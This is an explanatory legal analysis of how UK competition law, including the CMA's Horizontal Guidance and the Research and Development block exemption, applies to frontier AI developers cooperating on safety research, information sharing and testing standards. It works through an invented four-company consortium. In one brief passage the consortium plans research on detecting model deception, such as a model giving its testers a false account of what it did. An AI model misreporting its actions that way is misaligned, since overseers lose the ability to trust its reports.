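# UK competition law and joint AI safety research: the CMA's Horizontal Guidance and the block exemption orders

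## The UK rules on agreements between rivals and the safety cooperation they apply to

UK competition law prohibits agreements between businesses that restrict competition, but exempts some because of the benefits they bring. Both the ban and the exemptions come from Part I of the *Competition Act 1998*, which the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces. Part I has no special rules for AI. Companies that develop advanced AI models compete with one another, so the ordinary rules apply when they research safety together, exchange test results and incident reports, or agree on common safety standards.

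Developers have a practical reason to cooperate. A company that spends extra months testing a model may fall behind a rival that does not, and if every company reasons this way, the whole industry tests less than all of them would prefer. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) treats this race as a collective action problem and argues, in the context of US antitrust (competition) law, that cooperation between laboratories can ease it. One laboratory's testers may find a dangerous behaviour that another's missed, and a shared account of an accident may keep a competitor from repeating it.

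The same meetings can also harm competition. The CMA's *Guidance on the application of the Chapter I prohibition* (2023), usually shortened to the Horizontal Guidance, covers agreements between competitors and describes how cooperation on one matter can spill over into others. Rivals that talk regularly may disclose competitively sensitive information, which reduces a rival's uncertainty about how a business will act in the market. They may then find it easier to align their prices or output. A group can also shut out competitors that are not members, for example by denying them an important input. Members of a working group on testing before release, an example the CMA does not discuss, could easily learn when a rival plans to launch.

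AI developers are already cooperating on safety. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of tests each had run on the other's models. On 15 September 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), a republished Bloomberg story.

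The companies disagree about how large a legal obstacle they face. Lehane saw no need for an antitrust waiver and pointed to the airlines, which have long cooperated on safety. Three days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay urging restraint in developing the most advanced systems. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Amodei called on the US government to "mediate or at least enable" safety cooperation. Anthropic had asked US regulators in 2024 for guidance on what coordination the antitrust laws permit. Felstead points out that the possibility of an antitrust case may deter laboratories even where their fears are unfounded. Two US senators, Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, have proposed a narrow exception for sharing information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological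 threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data.

That debate concerns American law. Even if Congress passed an exception, a developer with British customers would still have to comply with the prohibition in the UK's Competition Act. The CMA has published no decision or guidance on safety cooperation between AI developers, so how the Act applies to them has to be inferred from principles written for other industries.

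### Who and what the prohibition covers

The main ban is called the Chapter I prohibition, after its place in the Act. It covers agreements between undertakings, concerted practices, and decisions by associations of undertakings. The CMA sets out the settled meaning of each term, drawing on the case law.

An undertaking is any person or body engaged in economic activity, whatever its legal form and however it is funded. This includes a non-profit that sells access to a model as well as a listed company. A parent and its wholly owned subsidiary count as one undertaking, so the prohibition does not apply to an arrangement between Alphabet and its Google DeepMind unit.

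Rivals might instead set up a jointly owned company to run their safety research. If the parents exercise decisive influence over that company, the CMA will generally not apply the prohibition to their agreements with it, as far as those agreements concern markets where the company is active. The parents are still separate from each other, so agreements between them can infringe the prohibition. These include the agreement to create the company (unless it amounts to a merger, which other rules cover), a later agreement to widen the company's scope, and a side deal that does not involve the company.

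An agreement exists if two or more undertakings have expressed a common will to cooperate, even without a signed contract. In its plain-language guide for businesses, *Collaborating with other businesses* (2025), the CMA says more broadly that when businesses work together, competition law treats this as an agreement.

A concerted practice is looser than an agreement. Businesses knowingly replace the uncertainty of competing with practical cooperation, without agreeing to do so. There must be contact between them, later conduct on the market, and a causal link from the contact to the conduct. If the heads of safety at two developers told each other how long they expected their next round of testing to take, and each company then moved its launch date, a court could find a concerted practice even though neither had promised anything. The public events of September 2026 are harder to classify.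 The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI quickly embraced Amodei's essay, but praising a published essay is not on its face a commitment to do anything, and the answer would depend largely on private contacts and later conduct.

An association of undertakings is a body through which businesses of the same general type represent and defend their interests on the market. Courts have applied the term to trade associations and professional regulators. The Frontier Model Forum looks like such a body, although no UK court or authority has had to decide whether it is. If it is one, a testing rule it adopted for its members would count as a decision of the association, which the Act would treat like an agreement among the members.

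The Horizontal Guidance covers horizontal agreements, which are made between businesses that compete or could compete. Actual competitors are active on the same product market in the same geographic area. A potential competitor has real and concrete possibilities of entering the market within a short time. Entry need not be certain, but a wish to enter is not enough. The CMA considers evidence such as preparatory steps towards entry and the views of businesses already in the market, because a company they regard as a likely entrant may put pressure on them simply by existing. A start-up with the money, staff and computing power to train its first large model could therefore be a potential competitor of the established developers. A firm that only tests other companies' models and has no plan to build its own probably could not. Its contract with a developer would be a vertical agreement,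 between businesses at different levels of the supply chain, for which the CMA has separate guidance.

### What it forbids and what it exempts

An agreement between undertakings breaches the prohibition if its object or effect is to restrict competition within the UK to an appreciable degree and no exemption applies. (An agreement restricts competition by object if it is harmful enough by its nature that the CMA need not prove its effects.) The *Competition Act 1998* gives examples, such as fixing prices and sharing markets. Another example, closely relevant to AI safety, is agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development or investment". A promise not to train models above a certain size, or to hold a model back until it passes a test, limits technical development in the ordinary sense of the words. An agreement that matches an example must still meet the test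 for a breach, so such a promise is not automatically unlawful, but a developer that made one to its rivals would struggle to argue that the Act was irrelevant.

The prohibition does not apply to what businesses do to comply with a requirement of UK law. The CMA states that businesses remain subject to it where public authorities merely encourage anti-competitive conduct or make it easier. This matters for proposals like Amodei's, because if a British minister invited the developers to a meeting and urged them to coordinate, the invitation alone would protect none of them. Ministers can, however, exclude agreements from the prohibition by order on grounds of public policy, as they did for grocery businesses in March 2020, at the start of the coronavirus pandemic.

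Agreements that restrict competition may still be lawful if they qualify for an individual or block exemption. Section 9 of the Act exempts an individual agreement whose benefits meet the conditions in that section, and the businesses relying on the exemption must prove that the agreement meets them. A block exemption is an order that exempts every agreement of a defined kind that meets the order's conditions. The Secretary of State makes the order on the recommendation of the CMA, which must first consider that agreements of that kind are likely to satisfy section 9. The block exemptions most relevant to safety cooperation are the Research and Development Order and the Specialisation Order, which covers agreements to specialise in or share production. Both came into force on 1 January 2023 and replaced EU regulations that the UK had kept after leaving the EU.

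If an agreement meets all the conditions of a block exemption order, the parties do not need to assess it against each condition in section 9. They must still be able to prove that the order covers the agreement, and the CMA can cancel the exemption for a particular agreement if it finds that the agreement does not meet the section 9 conditions.

### How a business assesses its own agreement

Until May 2004 a business could notify an agreement to the CMA's predecessor, the Office of Fair Trading, and ask for an individual exemption. While the application was pending, the Office could not fine it for that agreement. Parliament and ministers have since abolished notification. A business now has to use the CMA's Horizontal Guidance and the Competition Act 1998 to judge for itself, usually with its lawyers, whether its agreement is lawful. It learns that it was wrong only if the CMA or a claimant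 brings a case.

1. Are the parties separate undertakings, and do they compete or have a realistic prospect of competing? If they belong to a single undertaking, the prohibition does not apply to arrangements between them.
2. Is there an agreement, a concerted practice or a decision by an association?
3. Does the arrangement have the necessary connection with the UK?
4. Does UK law require the conduct, or does some other exclusion apply?
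5. Does the arrangement have the object or effect of restricting competition appreciably? If not, it is lawful under Chapter I and the assessment can stop.
6. If it does restrict competition, does it meet every condition of a block exemption? If it narrowly fails, can the parties change its terms so that it passes?
7. If no block exemption covers it, does it satisfy section 9? An agreement that fails here too is unlawful.

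A business may prefer to begin with the sixth question, whether the agreement meets the conditions of the Research and Development Order. An agreement that meets them is compatible with the prohibition even if it restricts competition, so the business would not need the harder analysis of object and effect.

The section 9 exemption applies only while its conditions are met, and an agreement can move into or out of the prohibition as the facts around it change, so the parties cannot rely on a single assessment indefinitely. Reassessment is a burden in AI, where a new model can change the market within months. A consortium that was harmless when its members were small may need to be reassessed after one of them has gained a third of the market. The parties also have to consider similar agreements elsewhere in the market, because the CMA assesses effects in context and several such agreements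 may together restrict competition where one alone would not.

The Chapter II prohibition, which bans the abuse of a dominant position, can also apply to an agreement, even one that complies with Chapter I.

### The authority of the guidance and of EU case law

The Horizontal Guidance explains how the CMA applies the Act. It is not law, and UK court judgments take precedence over it. The CMA says that the guidance cannot cover every scenario and that each agreement must be assessed on its own facts. An AI developer that follows the guidance carefully has good grounds to expect the CMA to agree with its assessment, but a court hearing a damages claim could read the Act differently. The CMA's web page for the guidance, *Horizontal agreements* (2023), gives a publication date of 16 August 2023 and showed no later update in January 2026.

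Much of the case law in the guidance comes from the EU courts. Under section 60A of the *Competition Act 1998*, UK courts and the CMA must avoid inconsistency with the principles and judgments of the EU Court of Justice from before the end of 2020, and must have regard to the European Commission's relevant decisions and statements from that period. They may depart from those principles and judgments for listed reasons, including differences between UK and EU markets and new forms of economic activity. An AI developer might well invoke the second reason.

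### Agreements made outside the UK

Most of the companies in the reported cooperation are headquartered in the United States and may well make their agreements there. The UK rule on such agreements changed after the CMA published its guidance.

Until 1 January 2025, section 2(3) of the *Competition Act 1998* limited the prohibition to agreements that the parties implemented, or intended to implement, in the UK. Section 119 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* removed that subsection and rewrote section 2(1) from that date. To be prohibited, an agreement must still have the object or effect of restricting competition within the UK. If the parties implement it in the UK, or intend to, it is enough that the agreement may also affect trade in the UK. Otherwise, it must be likely to have an "immediate, substantial and foreseeable effect" on trade within the UK.

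Suppose several developers agree in California to delay a new model everywhere, and so withhold it from British customers. A court could well hold that they have implemented the agreement in the UK, in which case the old rule would have covered it too. If they instead agree to divide safety research among their American laboratories, and carry out no part of the plan in the UK, the old rule would not have covered the agreement. The new rule lets the CMA act if it shows that the stricter test is met, for instance because British businesses will soon pay more for a safety tool that only one of the developers went on to build. A remote chance that British users will some day have a slightly different product would not be enough.

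The change does not apply to agreements, decisions or concerted practices that predate 1 January 2025. The Frontier Model Forum announced its information-sharing agreement on 28 March 2025. If the members also concluded it on or after 1 January, the new test applies. The old test still applies to any arrangement the same companies made before that date.

The CMA's Horizontal Guidance is out of date on territorial reach. It still lists implementation in the UK as a condition of the prohibition, with a footnote recording the government's plan to change the law. The guidance correctly states that a UK exemption has no force abroad, so developers that satisfy the Research and Development Order may still infringe EU competition rules, which have their own exemptions.

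### What follows from an infringement

A prohibited agreement is void. If the unlawful terms can be separated from the rest, a court may enforce what remains; otherwise nobody can enforce any of it. For safety cooperation, this may matter as much as a fine. Suppose a developer promises its rivals that it will run certain tests before every release, then breaks the promise. If the agreement is void, the rivals cannot enforce the promise in court, even though they relied on it.

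The CMA can also fine businesses that infringed the prohibition intentionally or negligently. In setting the fine, it must consider how serious the infringement was and the need to deter others. The *Competition Act 1998* caps the fine at 10% of the undertaking's turnover, and the order that defines turnover makes this a worldwide figure. A parent and the subsidiaries it controls form one undertaking, so the cap for an AI laboratory inside a large technology group would depend on the whole group's sales.

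Customers and competitors who suffer loss can claim damages. Once an infringement decision is final, a court hearing a claim based on it may not reconsider whether the infringement took place, so claimants need only prove their loss and that the infringement caused it. The *Enterprise Act 2002* also made it a criminal offence for individuals to enter into certain anti-competitive agreements.

### An example consortium and its three plans

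Four invented developers illustrate the rules. Ash has 30% of an assumed UK market for advanced AI models, Birch has 12%, Cedar 6% and Dene 3%. Together they hold 51%, and other companies hold the rest. The four are separate undertakings selling in the same market, so they are actual competitors and any agreement among them is horizontal.

The four want to do joint research on how to detect deception by models, such as when a model gives its testers a false account of what it has done. They also want a shared database where each would enter its evaluation results and reports of incidents involving its models. And they want to write a common standard for the tests a model should pass before release.

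Part 4 of the CMA's Horizontal Guidance covers the consortium's plan for joint research, Part 8 its plan to exchange information and Part 9 its plan for standards. If the consortium puts all three plans into one agreement, the general rule is that each Part applies to the piece of the cooperation it covers. The Parts can lead to different conclusions about the same term of the agreement, and the CMA has a rule for deciding which Part prevails when they do.

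The Horizontal Guidance uses joint pricing as an example. Competitors that only sell together at a common price are likely to restrict competition by object, but competitors that set a price jointly as part of making a product together generally do not, provided that the joint selling is objectively necessary for the joint production and proportionate to its aims, and the joint production does not harm competition. To decide which treatment applies, the CMA identifies the agreement's "centre of gravity". The Part of the guidance on that kind of cooperation then prevails in determining whether the agreement is treated as a restriction by object or by effect.

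The CMA gives particular weight to where the cooperation started and how far the parties have merged the various activities when it identifies the centre. When two companies agree to develop a product and to manufacture it jointly if the development succeeds, the centre is the research, because without its success there would be nothing to manufacture. The centre is production if they would have manufactured together anyway, or if they combine their factories completely but only some of their research.

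The CMA's examples all concern research, production and selling, and none involves a database or a technical standard, so the consortium would have to argue by analogy. If the database held only the results of experiments from the joint research, it would not exist without that research, and Part 4 should prevail. But the four also plan to enter incidents involving their own commercial models, and they would presumably want to do so even if the research on deception came to nothing. On the CMA's reasoning, the database then has its own centre of gravity, and the stricter treatment of information exchange applies to it. Much the same applies to the standard, unless it uses tests that the research has yet to produce.

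The tie-breaker applies only to the choice between Parts of the guidance. It does not affect the block exemptions, each of which applies to a stage of cooperation if that stage meets the order's own conditions. So even if research were the centre of gravity of the whole agreement, that would not bring the database or the standard within the Research and Development Order. Ash, Birch, Cedar and Dene would have to test each against the order's terms and, if the order did not cover it, against the rest of the Act.

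## When cooperation on safety restricts competition

Ash, Birch, Cedar and Dene need an exemption only for the parts of their plan that restrict competition. An agreement can restrict competition by object or by effect.

### Object and effect

A restriction by object is an agreement so harmful to competition by its nature that there may be no need to examine its effects. Courts interpret the category strictly. To decide whether an agreement qualifies, the CMA considers its terms, its objectives, and its economic and legal context, including the nature of the product and how the market works in practice. Past examples include price fixing, market sharing, bid rigging, exchanges of competitively sensitive information, limits on output or sales, and payments to a competitor to delay a launch. An agreement among AI developers to pause development could be compared to limits on output.

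The parties can try to take their agreement out of the category by pointing to its pro-competitive effects. They must show that these effects exist, are relevant and specific to the agreement, and are significant enough. The CMA then asks whether the agreement, despite its type, is incapable of harming the market or even helps competition. A public benefit does not automatically count as a pro-competitive effect. For example, a joint test that stops a model from helping someone make a weapon makes the public safer without making the developers compete any harder.

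An agreement that is not harmful enough by its nature to be a restriction by object can still restrict competition by effect. To do so, it must appreciably harm one or more parameters of competition, such as price, quality, output, innovation or variety, or be likely to harm them. It must also reduce the parties' independence, either by binding them or by changing their incentives. The assessment depends largely on the parties' market power, which is the ability to profitably keep prices above the competitive level for a time, or output, quality or innovation below it. An agreement can infringe the Chapter I prohibition even if the parties have less market power than dominance under Chapter II requires.

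To establish a restrictive effect, the CMA must compare competition under the agreement with the competition that would have existed without it, known as the counterfactual. Suppose two developers, Ash and Birch, agree that each will test its next model for eight weeks. If Ash would otherwise have stopped after three weeks, its customers get a better-tested model five weeks later, but Birch's customers get a less thoroughly tested one if Birch would otherwise have tested for twelve weeks to win over cautious buyers. Developers who argue that a race would have forced all of them to cut their testing are making a claim about the counterfactual, and they would do well to support it with past release schedules and internal budgets.

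Cooperation generally has no restrictive effect if objective factors, such as a lack of technical capability, would have prevented the parties from carrying out the project independently, unless a less restrictive form of cooperation would have worked. The Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist UK court, applied similar reasoning in 2017 to a new property website that limited its members' use of rival sites. It found no restrictive effect because the website could not have entered the market without the limit. Dene, with 3% of the market, may well lack the computing power to study deception in large models. Ash, with 30%, probably has it, so the consortium would have to explain why Ash could not do the work alone.

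The CMA uses the same kind of comparison to decide whether a business is a potential competitor, asking whether it would likely have invested in entering the market soon without the agreement. The business need not have a product ready to sell, and another company's patent is not in itself an insurmountable barrier. The agreement itself can be evidence of potential competition, since businesses seldom agree to share a market with a business they do not see as a possible rival. A laboratory that has trained a large model but sold nothing could therefore restrict competition by promising an established developer that it will stay out of the market.

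### Whether developers compete on safety

The CMA does not mention safety in its list of parameters, but safety can be an aspect of product quality. A bank that uses a model to handle customers' accounts has good reason to pay more for one that is less likely to leak data or follow a fraudster's instructions. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021), a study of how EU competition law applies to cooperation between AI companies, describes responsible development as "an essential competitive parameter". Its main evidence is the commercial and reputational damage that companies suffer when they fall short, as in the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data. Because that was a failure of privacy, it is better evidence for the general point than for any claim about a particular safety test.

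Other kinds of safety work, such as testing whether a model could help build a biological weapon, mostly protect people who never bought the product. Customers have less reason to pay for this work, so developers may compete on it only weakly, through their reputations. Whether they compete on a given kind of safety is a question of fact, and the answer could differ between two tests in the same agreement.

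Where developers compete on safety, an agreement to cap it restricts competition on quality. European carmakers broke EU law by agreeing not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. An agreed minimum is less of a threat to competition because each company can still exceed it, but it can reduce variety by removing cheaper, less thoroughly tested AI models from the market. A company's plans for safety work may also become competitively sensitive, because a rival that knows them can decide how little it needs to do.

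An agreement to run a certain safety test could restrict competition even if customers do not care about the test, because it could still raise prices or delay releases. However, if safety is part of quality, an agreement that improves safety gives customers a benefit that the developers can rely on under section 9.

### Minor agreements

The prohibition applies only to appreciable restrictions of competition. In judging whether a restriction is appreciable, the CMA takes into account the European Commission's 2014 notice on agreements of minor importance. Under that notice, an agreement between competitors does not appreciably restrict competition if their combined share is no more than 10% of any market the agreement affects. The threshold falls to 5% where parallel networks of similar agreements together restrict competition.

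Cedar and Dene have 9% between them, so an agreement involving only those two would normally be minor. If several other groups of developers had made similar agreements that together restricted competition, 9% would be too much. Any agreement that includes Ash or Birch exceeds the limit either way. An agreement over the limit is not presumed illegal, but the parties have to examine it in context.

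The 10% figure does not protect an agreement that restricts competition by object, however small the parties are, or one that contains a hardcore restriction. A hardcore restriction is a term, such as price fixing, that a block exemption order singles out and that removes the exemption from the whole agreement. The Act separately gives small businesses limited immunity from fines, but this immunity does not make their agreements lawful or cover price fixing.

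### Conduct required by law

The exclusion for conduct that the law requires covers only requirements imposed "by or under any enactment in force in the United Kingdom" and certain duties under the agreements on the UK's withdrawal from the EU. A narrow exception also applies where UK legislation leaves no room for competition.

A voluntary commitment does not meet this definition. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse reported on 4 December 2026 that companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI had signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible development that followed a meeting with King Charles. No enactment requires the companies to honour them, and the King's involvement does not change that. This does not make the pledges unlawful. The signatories remain largely independent if each can apply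 a principle in its own way, but an agreement on how all of them will apply it, with dates and thresholds, would need a separate assessment.

A testing duty under Californian or EU law is not a requirement of a UK enactment either. A developer rarely needs the exclusion just to obey a foreign statute, because a company that complies independently has made no agreement with its rivals. The risk arises when competitors agree on how to comply, for instance by doing only the legal minimum.

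The UK has no frontier AI statute that would supply the missing requirement. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) describes the present framework as a collection of existing laws, including competition law. According to the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, there is no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, has relied on voluntary cooperation. Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026) reports that on 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a new law on frontier AI and a legal duty of independent testing before release. Reynolds feared that Britain could lose access to the most advanced models if it passed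 such a law.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill may provide a narrower power. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced in October that the government would consider how the bill could better protect essential services. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), he also set out plans for responding to major incidents.

In the same month the government tabled a clause that, according to Smith (2026), would let it inspect AI companies and require them to test their models. Smith's article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, is an opinion piece critical of the plan. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reported on 28 November that the bill was still before Parliament and that the House of Lords was due to consider it again on 7 December. If the clause becomes law and ministers use it to order a test, a developer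 can run that test without infringing Chapter I. The exclusion would cover only what the order requires, so rivals who agreed among themselves to wait an extra month after the test would have to justify that delay in some other way.

### Restraints that a lawful project needs

Some lawful projects cannot work unless their members accept a limit on their freedom. The prohibition does not apply to such a limit, called an ancillary restraint, if it is objectively necessary for the project and proportionate to its aims, and if the project has neutral or positive effects on competition. In 1994, for example, the EU Court of Justice (ECJ) allowed a cooperative that bought farm supplies in bulk to bar its members from joining rival cooperatives, so long as the cooperative needed the bar to function properly and keep its bargaining power.

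A restraint passes the necessity test only if the project would be impossible without it. Making the project easier to run or more profitable is not enough. Suppose the consortium's members show one another weaknesses that attackers could exploit in their models. A duty to keep each weakness secret until the affected developer has fixed it could pass, because no developer would disclose anything without it. A ban on separate research into deception might save money and keep the members committed, but it would probably fail because four companies can do joint research while each also does its own.

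### The argument from a good purpose

Developers might hope that, more generally, the prohibition does not cover agreements made to protect the public.

1. The prohibition covers only agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition.
2. The object of an agreement is what the parties are trying to achieve.
3. Parties to a safety agreement are trying to prevent harm, so restricting competition is not their object.
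4. If an agreement serves a legitimate public aim, the restrictions needed to achieve that aim do not count as restrictive effects.
5. A safety agreement that goes no further than necessary is therefore outside the prohibition, and the parties do not need an exemption.

In *Competition Authority v Beef Industry Development Society Ltd* (2008), usually called BIDS, the ECJ rejected the idea that an agreement's object is simply what the parties hope to achieve. Irish beef processors had far more capacity than they needed. A study that the government and the industry jointly requested recommended cutting the number of processors from 20 to between four and six, and a ministerial task force reached similar conclusions. In 2002 the ten largest processors, with about 93% of the market, formed a society to carry out the plan. Companies that stayed in the industry would pay others to leave. Those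 leaving would close their plants, keep the land out of beef processing for five years and not compete for two years. The scheme would remove about a quarter of the industry's capacity.

The society argued that it wanted to make the industry more competitive, but the ECJ replied that the parties' intentions were irrelevant, even if they had only meant to deal with a crisis. An agreement can have a restrictive object while it "also pursues other legitimate objectives", and those objectives matter only when the parties seek an exemption. The judges inferred the object from how the scheme worked. It paid competitors to withdraw, kept their plants away from new entrants and discouraged the remaining companies from growing by charging them €11 for each animal above their usual volume, against €2 for the rest. The scheme's time limits did not help the society either, so AI developers could not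 prevent a pause from having a restrictive object merely by making it short.

The ECJ did not confine its reasoning to commercial aims, which weakens any objection from a developer that the beef processors wanted higher profits while its own agreement is meant to prevent a catastrophe. The European Commission (2008) welcomed the judgment as confirmation that agreements between competitors to restrict capacity or production are hardcore restrictions.

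BIDS did not settle how much a good purpose counts at the exemption stage, a question the Irish Supreme Court sent back to the High Court. The summary in vLex's *Competition Authority v Beef Industry Development Society Ltd and Another (Case C-209/07)* describes the scheme as far removed from more objectionable cartel practices, and notes that restrictive terms could be indispensable if reducing capacity was a valid objective. The society withdrew its claim for exemption in 2011, before the High Court ruled, according to *beef industry development society investigation* (2011), a case summary from the CCPC, the Irish competition authority.

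Difficult circumstances can also reduce a fine. French farming and meat federations agreed to limit beef imports during the mad cow disease crisis. According to The Cattle Site's *Commission Welcomes Judgment in French Beef Case*, the European Commission cut their fines by 60% because of the circumstances, but the largest was still €12 million.

The claim that necessary restrictions do not count as restrictive effects has better support. In *Wouters* (2002), the ECJ considered a Dutch Bar rule that stopped lawyers from forming partnerships with accountants. The court accepted that the rule was liable to limit production and technical development, words that also appear in the UK Act's list of examples. But it held that the rule did not infringe the prohibition, because the Bar could reasonably consider it necessary for proper legal practice, including lawyers' independence and their duty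 of secrecy. The ECJ took the same approach in *Meca-Medina* (2006), where two long-distance swimmers challenged the anti-doping rules under which they had been banned. It found that fair sport was a legitimate aim and that the swimmers had not shown the rules to be disproportionate.

This reasoning would make it easier for developers to defend a common testing rule than a limit on output. But the Dutch Bar regulated a profession under powers that Dutch law gave it, and the bodies that run international sport made the anti-doping rules. The Frontier Model Forum has no comparable authority over AI development. Part 3 of the Horizontal Guidance cites *Wouters* only on the meaning of an association of undertakings, so developers cannot tell from it how far the CMA would extend the case.

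The ECJ set a firmer limit in *European Superleague* (2023), a case about FIFA and UEFA rules that required the two football bodies' approval for new club competitions. The court confirmed that a legitimate public aim can justify a restriction by effect if the means are genuinely necessary and proportionate. It held that a restriction by object cannot be justified this way and is lawful only if it qualifies for an exemption.

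UK courts may take *European Superleague* into account but do not have to follow it, because the ECJ decided it after the end of 2020. A developer could therefore still argue in a UK court that *Wouters* covers a restriction by object. That argument looks weak because, under *BIDS*, legitimate aims are considered only at the exemption stage when the object is restrictive. *BIDS* predates the cut-off, so UK courts must avoid inconsistency with it unless one of the listed reasons for departure applies. Arguing from a good purpose is therefore most promising for rules that restrict competition only by effect and come from a body with real responsibility for the activity.

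### Fourteen forms of cooperation under EU law

Hua and Belfield applied the EU prohibition to fourteen proposals for cooperation between AI companies. They described each proposal and explained how it would make AI development safer or more beneficial, what competition concerns it might raise and how companies could reduce them. Companies could either redesign the agreement so that it fell outside the prohibition or rely on the EU exemption for efficiencies.

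Hua and Belfield divided the proposals into long-term strategies for much more advanced AI and nearer-term ways of building trust, such as mutual monitoring, information exchange and standard setting. The long-term strategies require the most of companies. Under the Windfall Clause, a developer would promise to share extraordinary profits. The Assist Clause comes from OpenAI's charter, in which the company promised to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that was close to building artificial general intelligence first. Hua and Belfield acknowledge that this could mean effectively shutting down a business, but argue that the extreme risks of advanced AI can justify the sacrifice.

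The study concludes that the proposals should not raise serious concerns if they are carefully structured. *BIDS* is a reason for caution about the Assist Clause. A company that announces such a policy on its own has made no agreement with its rivals. But if several developers bound themselves to withdraw once one of them was ahead, their agreement would encourage competitors to leave the market, which is what the ECJ condemned in the *BIDS* beef scheme. The study also predates *European Superleague* and the CMA's guidance, so its conclusions need checking against both before a British adviser relies on them.

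### Joint research, common tests and a promise to wait

Suppose the four members of the consortium jointly study how deception arises in AI models and publish everything they find. They agree nothing about prices, products or release dates, and each remains free to do its own research. This agreement does not resemble a restriction by object. It could still affect competition by slowing innovation if Ash and Birch would otherwise have raced to invent a detection method. Open publication removes much of the remaining risk, since companies outside the group can use the results too. If the research is too basic or too expensive for any member to do alone, the agreement probably does not restrict competition.

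A promise to run the same tests before each release is harder to assess. If the members may add further tests and decide for themselves when to release, the promise resembles a minimum quality standard, and the CMA would probably examine its effects. Their combined share of 51% is far above the limit for minor agreements. One likely problem is cost. In a market worth £10 billion a year, tests that cost each company £30 million would take 1% of Ash's revenue and 10% of Dene's, and a still smaller rival that felt obliged to match them might give up competing. The members could reply that they would all test less without a common minimum, which is again a claim about the counterfactual. If they promised to run these tests and no others, they would be agreeing not to compete on safety, and the CMA would have a much stronger case for a restriction by object.

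Suppose Ash promises Birch that it will not release its next model before Birch releases its own, so that Birch can finish testing without fear of losing customers. The promise removes competition over when to launch, and it resembles the payments for delay on the CMA's list. Ash receives no money, which is a real difference, but a return promise from Birch on a later model could be worth as much. The motive may be admirable, and Birch's model may well be safer, but after BIDS the motive is unlikely to prevent a finding of restriction by object. Cedar and Dene could not safely make the same promise to each other, because their 9% share would not protect them. Ash could instead decide alone, without any understanding with Birch, to hold its model until it passes Ash's own tests.

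## Joint safety research under the Research and Development Order

The consortium's study of deception may not restrict competition at all, but its members do not need to analyse the study's effects on competition if their agreement meets the conditions of the Research and Development Order, formally *The Competition Act 1998 (Research and Development Agreements Block Exemption) Order 2022*. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2022) explains that the Order is meant to give more certainty to businesses that are reluctant to rely on their own assessment under section 9.

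The Order largely keeps the EU rules it replaced. Most of its conditions concern the terms of the agreement. Competing parties must also have a combined market share of no more than 25% or, for some early research, show that enough rivals could do similar work.

### What counts as joint research

Article 2 defines research and development broadly, to include gathering know-how about products or technologies, theoretical analysis, experiments and "technical testing of products or processes". Two developers that jointly test a model for deception are therefore doing research and development, even if they invent nothing. Building the facilities they need for the tests also counts, as does obtaining intellectual property rights in the results.

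The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy notes that the 2022 definition covers earlier stages of research than the EU rules did. This helps safety researchers, who often start without a product in mind. The Order also recognises an "R&D cluster", research aimed at an objective that cannot be defined as a specific product or technology, or that is much broader than the products or technologies on one market. A study of why models deceive people would probably count as an R&D cluster.

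The parties can do research jointly in three ways. They can use a shared team, organisation or company, or jointly entrust the work to a third party. They can also divide the work among themselves as they think best, provided that each does some of the research.

It may be hard to tell whether developers have divided a piece of research between them or only exchanged findings. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, the work would have been joint if they had planned a single study and split the tests between them. The case for calling it joint would be weaker if each only gave the other access and let it choose its own tests. The consortium's database has a similar problem, because a developer that contributes results it obtained alone, for its own purposes, is not doing joint research.

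The Order also covers paid-for research, in which at least one party pays for the work and does none of it. If Ash and Birch fund a university's research on deception and the university signs the agreement, Ash and Birch are financing parties. If they instead agree between themselves to commission a laboratory under a separate contract, they are entrusting joint research to a third party. Either arrangement can qualify, though the parties count their market shares differently in each.

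An agreement about future research may be too general for the Order to cover. In one of the CMA's examples, three leading renewable energy companies sign a memorandum of understanding. It sets a common research agenda, rules for governing and monitoring the work, and a way for a company to pay to use the others' results. Separate contracts will cover the actual projects. The CMA concludes that the Order does not apply, because the memorandum does not relate to specific projects. It also concludes that the memorandum does not restrict competition.

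The same could be true of the safety work that Claims Journal reports OpenAI is doing with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, if the three have agreed only on which problems deserve study. It would no longer be true if one of them promised to leave a problem to another.

A research agreement may license intellectual property as long as the project needs the licences and they are not the agreement's main purpose. If Ash mainly wants to sell Birch the right to use a finished detector, adding a few joint experiments to the contract will not bring it within the Order.

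### Access to the results

Under article 5, the agreement must give every party access to the final results for further research and for commercial use. The parties must get access as soon as reasonably practicable after the results become available. Access means at least the right to use the results, along with any intellectual property and know-how that the research produced. One party may charge another for access, but not so much that the price effectively prevents it.

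The parties can limit commercial use of the results in two situations. Universities, research institutes and firms that sell research as a service may agree to use the results only for further research. Parties that divide the commercial work among themselves may limit each other's commercial rights to match that division. Neither exception lets them deny any party the use of the results for further research.

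The CMA illustrates the first exception with a pesticide producer that pays a university to improve one of its ingredients. The producer keeps all commercial rights, and the university may use the results only for more research. The two do not compete, so no market-share limit applies, and the agreement is exempt if it meets the other conditions. A developer could fund deception research on the same terms, but it could not stop the university from building on the findings in further research.

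The Order has no rule about publication. A short embargo would leave the university free to continue its work, but a permanent ban on disclosure could make its right to do further research of little use, because academics depend on publishing.

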